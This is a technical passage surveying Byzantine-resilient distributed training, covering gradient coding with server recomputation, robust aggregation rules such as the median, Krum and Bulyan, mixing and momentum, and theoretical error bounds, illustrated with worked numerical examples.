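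Nine may be plenty. In an unchecked round the server takes a plain average, which a single false vector can move anywhere. While all $f$ Byzantine workers are still active, the probability that an update is false is

$$\bigl(1-(1-p)^f\bigr)(1-q),$$

or 87% for $f=5$, $p=0.5$ and $q=0.1$. The scheme therefore does not recover the exact gradient in every round. It guarantees only eventual convergence. The server sooner or later expels every worker that keeps cheating, and from then on training is ordinary SGD, which Gupta and Vaidya assume converges from any starting point.

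For a convex loss, which has no misleading local minima, the early damage wears off. With a neural network, the false steps may lead training to a different and worse minimum, and reaching it would still satisfy Gupta and Vaidya's definition of success. Real training also stops at some point, so a worker could behave honestly until the last round and then send a vector that replaces the model. There is a 90% chance that the server would not check that round.

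Gupta and Vaidya suggest adjusting $q$ during training. Their rule minimises a weighted sum of the square of the efficiency lost and the square of the chance of a false update, with weight $1-e^{-\text{loss}}$ on the second. For $f=5$ and $p=0.5$, $q$ is about 0.88 when the loss is 2 and about 0.11 when the loss is 0.1. This suits models whose loss approaches zero. The loss of a language model often levels off near 2, so the server would keep checking most rounds. The server must also guess $p$, which the attacker chooses. They also mention a simpler improvement, checking outliers and workers with a poor record more often.

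### Letting the server recompute a few gradients

The server can also settle disputes by computing a gradient itself. The scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues does this to recover the exact sum in every round with as few as $f+1$ copies. Workers form groups as in DRACO's repetition code, and each worker sends the sum of its group's gradients. If everyone in the group agrees, the server accepts the sum. If two workers disagree, the server narrows the dispute down to one gradient and computes only that one, since recomputing the whole sum would take as much computation as a worker does.

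*Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of the work, includes a small example with four gradients, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The honest worker reports their sum, 10, and the Byzantine worker reports 2.

1. The server asks both workers for the sum of the first two gradients. Both answer 3, so they must disagree about the last two, which add up to 7 according to the honest worker and to −1 according to the other.
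2. The server asks both for the third gradient. Both answer 3, which leaves 4 and −4 as their values for the fourth.
3. The server computes the fourth gradient, gets 4, and expels the worker that claimed −4.

The search always ends at a single disputed gradient, wherever the Byzantine worker chooses to lie, because if two totals differ, at least one of their halves differs too. An honest worker will not be blamed, because everything it has claimed, directly or by implication, is true. With 10,000 gradients, the search takes 14 halvings. The messages are small because the server only has to follow one coordinate in which the two totals differ. At each step, one worker sends a single number and the other accepts or rejects it with one bit.

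Extra copies reduce the number of recomputations. Suppose $f+u$ workers hold each gradient, so that at least $u$ of them are honest. Honest workers always agree, so the server can dismiss any answer with fewer than $u$ supporters without recomputing. A wrong answer therefore needs the support of at least $u$ Byzantine workers to avoid dismissal. Before recomputing, the server asks every worker on both sides of a dispute to accept or reject the disputed value, and it recomputes only if each side has at least $u$ supporters. Each recomputation then exposes at least $u$ Byzantine workers, so the server needs at most $\lfloor f/u \rfloor$ recomputations, where the brackets mean rounding down.

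Hofmeister and colleagues also proved that no scheme with this group assignment can guarantee the correct sum with fewer. For example, suppose $f=4$ and $u=2$, and six workers, A to F, hold the same gradients. A and B dispute the value of $g_1$ that the other four report, and C and D dispute the value of $g_2$ that the other four report. If the server recomputes only $g_1$ and finds that A and B lied, two Byzantine workers remain. They could be C and D, or they could be E and F, in which case A and B also lied about $g_2$. Both possibilities fit what the server has seen, so it has to recompute $g_2$ as well.

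The table gives the trade-off for four Byzantine workers, all in the same group.

| Copies of each gradient | Honest copies guaranteed ($u$) | Gradients the server may have to recompute | Byzantine share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 44% |

The sixth copy halves the number of recomputations the server needs in the worst case. The eighth doesn't reduce that number, but it lets the server go without one slow worker's answer and still need only one recomputation. With nine copies, DRACO's $2f+1$, a majority vote is enough.

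Recomputing gradients takes the server little computation if each gradient comes from a single training example. Hofmeister and colleagues consider a case with ten Byzantine workers, 10,000 gradients and a million parameters. With 11 copies instead of DRACO's 21, the workers send 48% less data in total. The server computes at most ten gradients itself, while each worker computes 10,000.

### Why a Byzantine majority is no longer fatal

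In the first row of the table, four of the five workers in the group are Byzantine. Exact recovery would be impossible here under DRACO's rules, because the server has only the workers' messages. If the server computes the gradient itself, the result doesn't depend on how many workers send a different one.

Hofmeister and colleagues illustrate this with a game. Three players know eight numbers, which they have put in sealed envelopes, and two of the three are liars. A fourth player, Dan, has to find the sum. He can't rely on a vote, because the liars can agree on a false answer. But if he opens an envelope whose contents two players dispute, he exposes at least one liar. After he has opened at most two envelopes, every player not exposed as a liar agrees with the honest one.

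One honest holder of each gradient is therefore enough, which raises the limit on Byzantine workers from $f \le (n-1)/2$ to $f \le n-1$. But if more than half of the workers are Byzantine, the required $f+1$ copies exceed half of $n$, so the average worker has to compute more than half of the batch. Training then runs less than twice as fast as on one honest worker, however large the cluster. Recomputation is more useful in a large cluster with a few Byzantine workers, which might all end up in the same group.

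### Other assignments and other computations

Bisection between two workers requires them to hold the same gradients. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (Jain, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) extends bisection to any assignment in which every gradient has the same number of copies, such as DRACO's cyclic one. When no two workers have the same task, the server compares sums that it decodes from different sets of workers.

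In the three-worker code of Tandon and colleagues, for example, $z_1+z_3$ and $z_2+2z_3$ should both equal the full sum. If worker 3 adds an error $e$, the results are off by $e$ and $2e$, so they differ unless $e$ is zero. In general, the server compares $f+1$ overlapping sets, because with fewer the Byzantine workers could make every set return the same false sum. If two sets disagree, the server bisects between them, as it did between two workers.

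This generality requires more recomputations, up to $f+1-u$ instead of $\lfloor f/u \rfloor$. Four Byzantine workers and six copies, for example, require up to three instead of two. Jain and colleagues left open whether the number could be lower and did not address rounding, which matters when a code multiplies gradients by real weights.

*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) partly answers this question for arbitrary independent tasks, where the server needs every individual result, not just their sum. If workers report every result separately, $\lfloor f/u \rfloor$ recomputations are enough for any balanced assignment. In training, each worker would have to send every gradient separately instead of one sum, which is a lot of data. To limit this, one worker per task sends the result and the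 others each reply with a single yes-or-no bit.

Rajesh and colleagues also found that staggered assignments can do better than groups. A Byzantine worker can only cause disputes about tasks it holds, and in a cyclic assignment few workers share many tasks. The worst-case attack needs $k$ tasks with at least $uk$ workers in common. If $k^*$ is the largest such $k$ and the number of tasks is a multiple of $n$, the server needs $\min\{k^*, \lfloor f/u \rfloor\}$ recomputations in a cyclic assignment. With 30 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and eleven copies of each of 30 tasks, the server needs six recomputations instead of ten. With 300 tasks it needs ten again, because several tasks have exactly the same holders. Training usually involves far more examples than workers, so the gain will mostly disappear.

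Some computations are much easier to check than to perform. Suppose a worker returns $\mathbf{C}$ as the product of two matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$. Freivalds' algorithm draws a random vector $x$ and tests whether $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{B}x) = \mathbf{C}x$. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the test takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. Tang, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Verifiable Coded Computing*, use this kind of check against Byzantine workers and reserve coding for stragglers and privacy. Their system ran up to 4.2 times as fast as one that used Lagrange coding for all three.

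When checking a result takes little computation, workers can do the checking themselves. The scheme of Augustine and colleagues handles computations in which some tasks need the results of others, and it tolerates any fixed fraction of Byzantine workers below 100%. The server assigns several workers to each task, one after another. Each new worker first checks the results of some of its predecessors and computes the task itself only if none of those results is correct. On average, little more than one honest worker computes each task.

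Augustine and colleagues assume that a check requiring little computation exists, which is a strong assumption for a whole neural-network gradient. Cryptographic proofs can verify any program, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. A proof for one training step of a 125-million-parameter network took about 15 minutes to produce.

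### Rounds, server capacity and identities

Bisection replaces one long message with many short exchanges. In Hofmeister and colleagues' example with ten Byzantine workers and 11 copies, a single training step could require up to 290 rounds of communication. The delay may be tolerable within a datacentre, but over the internet it could take longer than computing the gradients. If the Byzantine workers stay the same, the server can expel each one it catches, so the whole run contains at most ten such searches. If the adversary can corrupt a different set in every step, the delay can recur in every step, and expulsion removes workers that may since have become honest. DRACO has neither problem, because it decodes each round from the answers it already has.

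The server also needs the training data, the current model and enough memory to compute at least one gradient. Its results must match those of the honest workers bit for bit, even though they may use different hardware. For a large language model, even one example's gradient can exceed what a modest server can handle. Arun and colleagues' Verde system addresses this by narrowing the check to a single operation. Several providers each train the whole model and periodically store checkpoints. If their final models differ, a referee finds the first training step at which they diverged, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, at which they diverged. The referee repeats only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

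The search requires the providers to rerun parts of the training and record finer checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the run and need a few hundred gigabytes of storage for a model with 8 billion parameters. The result is correct if at least one provider is honest, but the referee accepts a false model if all of them are dishonest.

Schemes that expel culprits all assume that an expelled worker stays out. In an open network it can come back under a new name, and *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026) points out that an adversary there may create many identities from the start. No choice of $f$ is then safe, because even $f+1$ copies may all belong to one attacker. *Game of Coding* (2026) relies on incentives instead. The server accepts a set of answers only if the highest and lowest are close enough, and then uses their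 midpoint. An attacker that gains nothing from rejected answers has to keep its errors small, but the server gives up exact recovery.

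## How does robust aggregation work without redundancy?

In robust aggregation, only one worker computes each gradient, so the server can't check a worker's result against another result for the same task. The server can only compare it with gradients computed on other data, which differ even when every worker is honest. The server tries to estimate the average of the honest gradients, and it relies on honest workers being in the majority and sending broadly similar gradients.

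Suppose five workers are training a model with a single parameter. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a Byzantine worker sends −100. The mean of the honest values is 1.05, but the mean of all five is −19.16.

### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rule is the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the server sorts the $n$ values it receives and takes the middle one. In the example this gives 1.0, and it would still give 1.0 if the Byzantine worker sent −1,000,000 or 0.5, because only the order of the values matters. As long as $f < n/2$, the median of each coordinate lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

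The trimmed mean uses more of the data. For each coordinate, the server discards the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest values and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted values, the result is

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j)}.$$

With $f=1$, the server drops the lowest value, −100, and the highest, 1.2, and the average of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 is again 1.0. It drops an honest value because the false one could be at either end. A false value can survive the trimming, but then fewer than $f$ of the values dropped on each side are false, so it lies between two honest values and can't be extreme. This rule also needs $f < n/2$, or nothing would be left to average.

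Aggregating each coordinate separately can produce a vector that no worker sent. Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, give an example with the vectors (3, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4), (6, 3) and (8, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (3, 3), and the trimmed mean with $f=1$ is (4, 3). The result can also be useless. If three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model doesn't move, although the average gradient is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

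### Geometric median

The geometric median treats each gradient as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors:

$$\mathrm{GM}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \arg\min_{v}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v-g_i\|.$$

The geometric median behaves as if every worker pulled it towards its own vector with the same force, however far away that vector is. A Byzantine worker can't pull harder by sending a more distant vector, and $f$ of them can't outpull an honest majority. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. At 1.0, the workers at 1.1 and 1.2 pull up while those at 0.9 and −100 pull down, and the forces cancel. For the three vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is their average.

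No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The algorithm starts from a guess, averages the vectors with more weight on those nearer the guess, and repeats this from the new point.

### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

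Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017, in the same paper that ruled out linear combinations. The idea is to pick one worker's gradient that has many close neighbours. The server gives each gradient a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other gradients nearest to $g_i$. It then uses the gradient with the lowest score and ignores the rest. A false gradient has at most $f-1$ accomplices, so at least $n-2f-1$ of its neighbours are honest, and a false gradient far from the honest ones gets a high score. Krum requires $n-2f > 2$, as *Fall of Empires* (2019) notes.

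In the example, each value has two neighbours. The scores are 0.02 for 1.0 and 1.1, 0.05 for 0.9 and 1.2, and about 20,382 for −100. The server picks either 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how it breaks ties.

Using one gradient wastes the others, which would help average out the noise. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ gradients with the lowest scores, and *PIRATE* (2019) describes it as an interpolation between Krum and averaging. With $m=4$ the result is 1.05, the mean of the honest gradients, but with $m=5$ it is −19.16 again. In general $m$ should be at most $n-f$, because any larger selection must include a false gradient if $f$ workers are Byzantine.

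Both rules have a weakness in models with many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest gradients vary independently in each, with a standard deviation of 1. Two honest gradients are then about 1,414 apart. An attacker who takes the honest mean and adds 900 to a single coordinate is only about 1,345 away from each honest gradient. The false gradient therefore gets the lowest score, and one parameter moves hundreds of times further than it should. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report that Krum's inventors recognised this problem in 2018 and proposed Bulyan in response.

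Bulyan combines Krum with a coordinate-wise rule. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the winner each time, until it has $n-2f$ gradients. For each coordinate, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median, which removes an extreme value in a single coordinate. Because both stages discard values, Bulyan needs many workers and tolerates only $f \le (n-3)/4$. Five workers are too few even for $f=1$. With two more honest workers sending 0.8 and 1.3, the server would select five honest values, leaving out either 0.8 or 1.3. The average of the middle three would be 1.1 if it left out 0.8 and 1.0 if it left out 1.3.

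| Rule | Result in the five-worker example | Condition on $f$ | Most Byzantine workers among 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −19.16 | $f = 0$ | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | $f < n/2$ | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | $f < n/2$ | 12 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | $f < n/2$ | 12 |
| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 | $f < (n-2)/2$ | 11 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=4$ | 1.05 | $f < (n-2)/2$ | 11 |
| Bulyan | needs seven workers | $f \le (n-3)/4$ | 5 |

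A more recent rule, centred clipping, shortens distant gradients instead of discarding them. The server starts from a guess $v$, such as the previous round's result, and computes

$$v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - v)\,\min\Bigl(1, \frac{\tau}{\|g_i - v\|}\Bigr),$$

so no worker can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. With $v=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, the example gives 0.94. The difficulty lies in choosing the radius $\tau$, which should depend on how much the honest gradients differ. Karimireddy and colleagues recommended the rule anyway because a simple fixed setting worked well in their experiments.

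### One definition for all the rules

At first, each rule came with its own analysis and its own assumptions. Many had no proof that covered a whole training run. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the definition that most of the theory now uses. A rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for all vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n-f$ workers,

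$$\bigl\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\bigr\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar x_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. If $S$ is the set of honest workers, the left side is the rule's squared error, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest gradients.

In the example, the median has a squared error of $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the honest variance is 0.0125, a ratio of 0.2. But the definition covers every set $S$, because the server doesn't know who is honest. The worker that sent −100 might be an honest one with unusual data, and the one that sent 1.2 might be Byzantine. The honest mean would then be −24.25 and the median would be off by 25.25, but the honest variance would be about 1,913, so the ratio would rise only to 1/3. Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/3 here. Plain averaging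 has no finite coefficient.

When all the honest vectors are identical, the right side is zero, so the rule must return that vector exactly. Pinot and Gupta point out that any rule with a finite $\kappa$ then works like a majority vote.

The definition splits a convergence proof into two separate parts. One part shows that training works if the server's gradient is off by no more than $\kappa$ times the honest variance, whichever rule the server uses. The other part finds $\kappa$ for a particular rule. Anyone who invents a new rule only has to do the second part, and any improvement to the first applies to all existing rules.

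Earlier attempts at a common definition gave looser results. One of them measured disagreement among honest workers by the largest distance between any two of their vectors, and its bound for the coordinate-wise median grew with the number of workers or parameters. The bound based on $\kappa$ doesn't. Squared errors and variances both add up over coordinates, so a $\kappa$ that holds for each coordinate also holds for the whole vector.

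Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, took the separation further by showing that a server using a rule with a known $\kappa$ faces the same problem as a single machine whose gradients contain a bounded error. Optimisation theorists have studied that problem for years, so the paper could adapt accelerated methods, which need fewer rounds of communication, without designing a new proof around the Byzantine workers. But the definition doesn't cover every defence. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, exclude methods that score workers using clean data held by the server, because such data are often unavailable.

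### False gradients inside the honest spread

An extreme false gradient is the easy case, since all these rules either drop it or limit its effect. Suppose the Byzantine worker instead copies the lowest honest worker and sends 0.9, so that nobody can tell from the five numbers which one is false. Krum selects the value closest to its nearest neighbours, which is now 0.9, and its error is 0.15, three times the error with −100. Multi-Krum with $m=4$ averages 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and returns 0.975 instead of the exact honest mean.

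Karimireddy and colleagues describe a well-known attack of this kind, *A Little Is Enough*, in which the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest gradients and send $\mu - z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that the result passes for ordinary noise. The shift in each round is slight but always in the same direction, so it accumulates, while honest noise largely cancels over time. A thousand random errors of size 0.05 typically add up to about 1.6, but a thousand in the same direction add up to 50.

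The spread matters most when the true gradient is small, as it often is late in training. *Fall of Empires* gives an example with honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two false ones of −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is within the honest range, as guaranteed, but points the wrong way because that range includes both signs. False values of −0.2 and −0.3 would have had the same effect.

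Colluding attackers can also exploit the way Krum counts neighbours. When $n = 2f+3$, each score is the sum of $f+1$ distances. If all $f$ attackers send the same vector, each attacker's score, unlike an honest gradient's, includes $f-1$ zero distances, so only the distances to two honest neighbours add to it. *Fall of Empires* proves that in this case, with enough workers, sending a small negative multiple of the honest mean can make Krum's expected output point away from the true gradient.

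Whether a hidden attack is the most damaging depends on the aggregation rule. Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, with very different data. Under the hidden attack *A Little Is Enough*, Krum reached only 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, compared with 51% when the attackers reversed the sign of the gradient. The coordinate-wise median did better under the hidden attack, with 69% accuracy compared with 28% under reversed signs. When honest workers' data differ this much, even a reversed gradient may not stand out.

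### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

If attackers hide in the honest spread, an obvious countermeasure is to make the spread smaller. Each worker could use a larger mini-batch, since a batch of $b$ examples divides the variance of the sampling noise by $b$, but the worker then has to compute more gradients. Worker momentum gets much of the benefit without that cost. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that average instead of the latest gradient:

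$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t .$$

This averages over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ gradients, or ten for $\beta = 0.9$. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance eventually falls by a factor of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 19 for $\beta=0.9$ and 199 for $\beta=0.99$. If the values in the five-worker example differ only through sampling noise, then with $\beta=0.9$ the honest values would lie more than four times closer together, and an attacker copying the lowest one would typically shift Krum's result by about 0.03 instead of 0.15.

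Workers have to average their gradients over time before the server applies its aggregation rule. If the server instead averaged the rule's outputs over time, the honest workers' noise would fade but a constant bias from the attackers would remain. Ruan and colleagues proved that without momentum, sampling noise causes a lasting error that no choice of step size removes, and that worker momentum eliminates this part of the error.

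The drawback of momentum is that the average includes older gradients from earlier versions of the model, so a large $\beta$ requires smaller steps. Momentum also doesn't help with differences between the workers' data. If a hospital has unusual patients, momentum makes its gradient less noisy but no less unusual. Karimireddy and colleagues found that on such data momentum alone was not enough against the strongest attacks.

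### Mixing gradients before applying a rule

When honest workers disagree, even a single Byzantine worker can greatly distort the output of some aggregation rules. If 50 honest workers send −1, 50 send +1, and one Byzantine worker also sends +1, the honest mean is zero, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and averages the remaining 49 values of −1 and 50 of +1, which gives about 0.01. Its $\kappa$ shrinks as the share of Byzantine workers falls, whereas the other three rules have a $\kappa$ of at least 1/3 however small that share is.

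Robust aggregation can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model with 20 honest workers, each holding different digits from a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, but the coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4%, because its updates mostly reflected the common digits.

Their remedy was bucketing. The server shuffles the gradients, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With $s=2$, the five values might form the buckets (0.9, 1.2), (1.0, 1.1) and (−100), whose averages are 1.05, 1.05 and −100, giving a median of 1.05. On average, bucketing divides the variance among honest inputs by $s$, but one false gradient corrupts its bucket's average, so the Byzantine share can rise by the same factor. In the example it rises from one in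 five to one in three. To keep an honest majority in the worst case, $s$ can be at most $n/(2f)$. On the unbalanced digits, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy to 95.6%.

The improvement depends on the shuffle. If every gradient lands in a bucket with similar ones, the averages are as far apart as the original gradients were. Allouah and colleagues argued that attackers have their best chance in such rounds, and proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no randomness. The server replaces each gradient with the average of the $n-f$ gradients closest to it, including the gradient itself, and then applies a robust rule to the results.

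In the five-worker example, the four values closest to any honest value are the four honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest value with their average, 1.05. The false value becomes the average of −100, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which is −24.25. Four of the five inputs are now 1.05, so the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return 1.05. In the example with 101 workers, mixing turns every −1 into 0 and every +1 into 0.02, and the median's error falls from 1 to 0.02.

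Mixing helps less when the false value hides. If the fifth worker sends 0.9, mixing halves Krum's error from 0.15 to 0.075, but it raises the median's error from 0.05 to 0.075. What the theory promises is a better worst case. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1).$$

With ten Byzantine workers among 1,000, this reduces the median's proven coefficient from about 4.1 to about 0.41. The bound is no improvement when more than about one worker in nine is Byzantine, because $8f/(n-f)$ then exceeds 1.

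Experiments suggest that mixing helps beyond that point. In the MNIST tests with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks against every combination. The table gives each combination's accuracy under its most damaging attack. Training without Byzantine workers reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
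| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse in this comparison, probably because up to four of only nine buckets could contain a false gradient. The median and the trimmed mean give the same result with bucketing because trimming four of nine values at each end leaves only the middle one. With mixing, the choice of rule matters much less, though the worst of the five attacks still causes a drop of about 20 to 30 percentage points. The networks were small, and testing five attacks cannot show how the rules would perform under the worst possible one.

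### Newer optimisers

Most of this work assumed that the server subtracts the combined gradient from the model, but many large models are now trained with optimisers that transform the gradient first. One such optimiser, Muon, orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix so that the update has the same strength in every direction it affects. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combined Muon with robust aggregation. Honest workers send their momentum, and the server applies a robust rule, then orthogonalises the result and takes a step of fixed size, so an attacker can change the step's direction but can't lengthen it.

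The proof for Muon needed a new version of the robustness condition because Muon's measure of a matrix's size differs from the squared distances used to define $\kappa$. The proof confirms that momentum reduces the effect of sampling noise, but differences between the workers' data still leave an error.

In their main experiments, Malinovsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds, using 25 workers with very different data, five of them Byzantine. The server used bucketing and the geometric median. Under an attack that adapted to the defence, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy, and the next best optimiser, which uses only the signs of the combined momentum, reached 41.3%. Much of that gap comes from Muon's faster learning, since the two reached 88.0% and 54.3% without any attack. The researchers therefore also started Muon and a simpler normalised method from the same trained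 model. Over another 200 rounds, Muon lost 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points less accuracy than the simpler method under two attacks, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

The robust rule still mattered under strong attack. In another test, the attackers tried four false messages against the server's current rule in each round and used the results to choose which one to send. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median, and from 88.7% to 10.0% with plain averaging of the buckets. Under milder attacks, plain averaging did as well as the geometric median or better.

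## How large an error does robust aggregation leave?

A robust rule's error depends on how much the honest workers' gradients differ. Some of this variation is sampling noise, which larger batches, more data and momentum reduce. The rest comes from heterogeneity, the differences between the workers' data, which leave an error, called the error floor, however long training runs.

Suppose four honest workers send −3, 0, 2 and 5 for a model with one parameter, and a Byzantine worker sends −100. The honest mean is 1, but the median of all five values is 0 and the trimmed mean is −0.33. If the honest values differ only because of noise, reducing it would bring both results closer to the honest mean.

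If the honest workers' values differ because their data differ, the error persists. Let each honest worker's loss be $\tfrac12(w-a_i)^2$, with gradient $w-a_i$ and minimum at $w=a_i$. At $w=0$, the four gradients correspond to $a_i = 3, 0, -2$ and $-5$, so the best model for all four workers together is the average of the $a_i$, −1. A server that uses the median stays at $w=0$. With the trimmed mean, the model moves to 1/3 and stops there, which is further from −1 than its starting point.

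The value 1/3 is the average of 3, 0 and −2, so the trimmed mean has found the best model for three of the honest workers and left out the one with $a_i=-5$. Liu describes a result by Su and Vaidya that covers such cases. For one-parameter models with convex losses, the server can always minimise some weighted average of the honest losses, but it can guarantee substantial weight to only $n-2f$ of the $n-f$ honest workers.

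### When all the data come from one source

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much damage Byzantine workers can do without heterogeneity. Each worker holds $N$ examples drawn independently from the same source and uses all of them in every round. The error is the distance between the trained parameters and the best parameters for the source as a whole. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point, the error with the coordinate-wise median is of the order

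$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} \;+\; \frac1N,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The trimmed mean has the same error without the $1/N$. Each term has its own cause:

- $\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$ comes from the attack. An honest gradient is typically off by about $1/\sqrt N$, so false gradients can hide within that distance, and they make up a share $f/n$ of the total.
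- $\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$ comes from having only $nN$ examples, and would remain if every worker were honest.
- $\frac1N$ comes from skewness. When gradients are spread unevenly around their mean, the median differs from the mean however many honest workers there are.

With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples each, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001. With only 16 examples each, they are 0.025, 0.025 and 0.0625, so the trimmed mean is the better choice. But it requires an upper limit on $f$, and its proof makes a stronger assumption than the median's about how rare extreme gradients are. The attack term exceeds the data term only if $f > \sqrt n$.

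Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the first two terms, however much the machines communicate. The attack term is unavoidable because honest gradients are noisy, so attackers can send false values that look like honest ones. Suppose honest gradients follow a bell curve and each worker is Byzantine with a probability of 10%. The attackers can then choose their values so that two bell curves about 0.28 standard deviations apart produce the same distribution of reports. Even with infinitely many workers, the server couldn't tell which mean was correct.

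The error can be much larger when the number of parameters $d$ is large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if the only assumption is a limit on the gradients' variance in each direction, coordinate-wise rules can have an error $\sqrt d$ times the optimum, which is 1,000 times for a million parameters. But for any fixed model, every term shrinks as $N$ grows, so the attackers' influence becomes negligible with enough data from a single source.

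### When the workers' data differ

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found the corresponding limits for heterogeneous data. If $L_i$ is worker $i$'s loss and $L_H$ the average loss of the honest workers, they assume that for every model $w$

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(w)-\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 .$$

$G^2$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. $B^2$ limits how fast the disagreement can grow away from that model. In the example with −3, 0, 2 and 5, all four gradients change by the same amount when $w$ changes, so $B=0$ and $G^2$ is their variance, 8.5.

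Earlier work mostly set $B$ to zero, which excludes even simple regression problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest workers whose gradients are $w$ and 0. The variance is $w^2/4$, which no constant $G^2$ can bound. The average gradient is $w/2$, whose square is also $w^2/4$, so $G=0$ and $B=1$ describe the example exactly.

Their theorem states that an algorithm can guarantee a limited error on all such problems only if

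$$\frac fn < \frac{1}{2+B^2},$$

and that the excess loss it can guarantee is then at least

$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-2f-B^2f\bigr)},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the honest workers' average loss. The limit on $f/n$ is the breakdown point.

The server can do no better because it can't tell an unusual honest worker from a Byzantine one. Suppose there are five workers, at most one of them Byzantine, and each reports a loss of the form $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$. Worker 1 reports $a=4$ and the other four report $a=0$. If worker 1 is Byzantine, the best model for the honest workers is 0. If worker 1 is honest and one of the others is Byzantine, the best model for the honest workers is the average of 4, 0, 0 and 0, which is 1. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any model it chooses is at least 0.5 away from the best one in at least one case, and its excess loss there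 is at least 0.125. The formula gives exactly this value for $n=5$, $f=1$, $\mu=1$, $B=0$ and $G^2=3$, the variance of 4, 0, 0 and 0.

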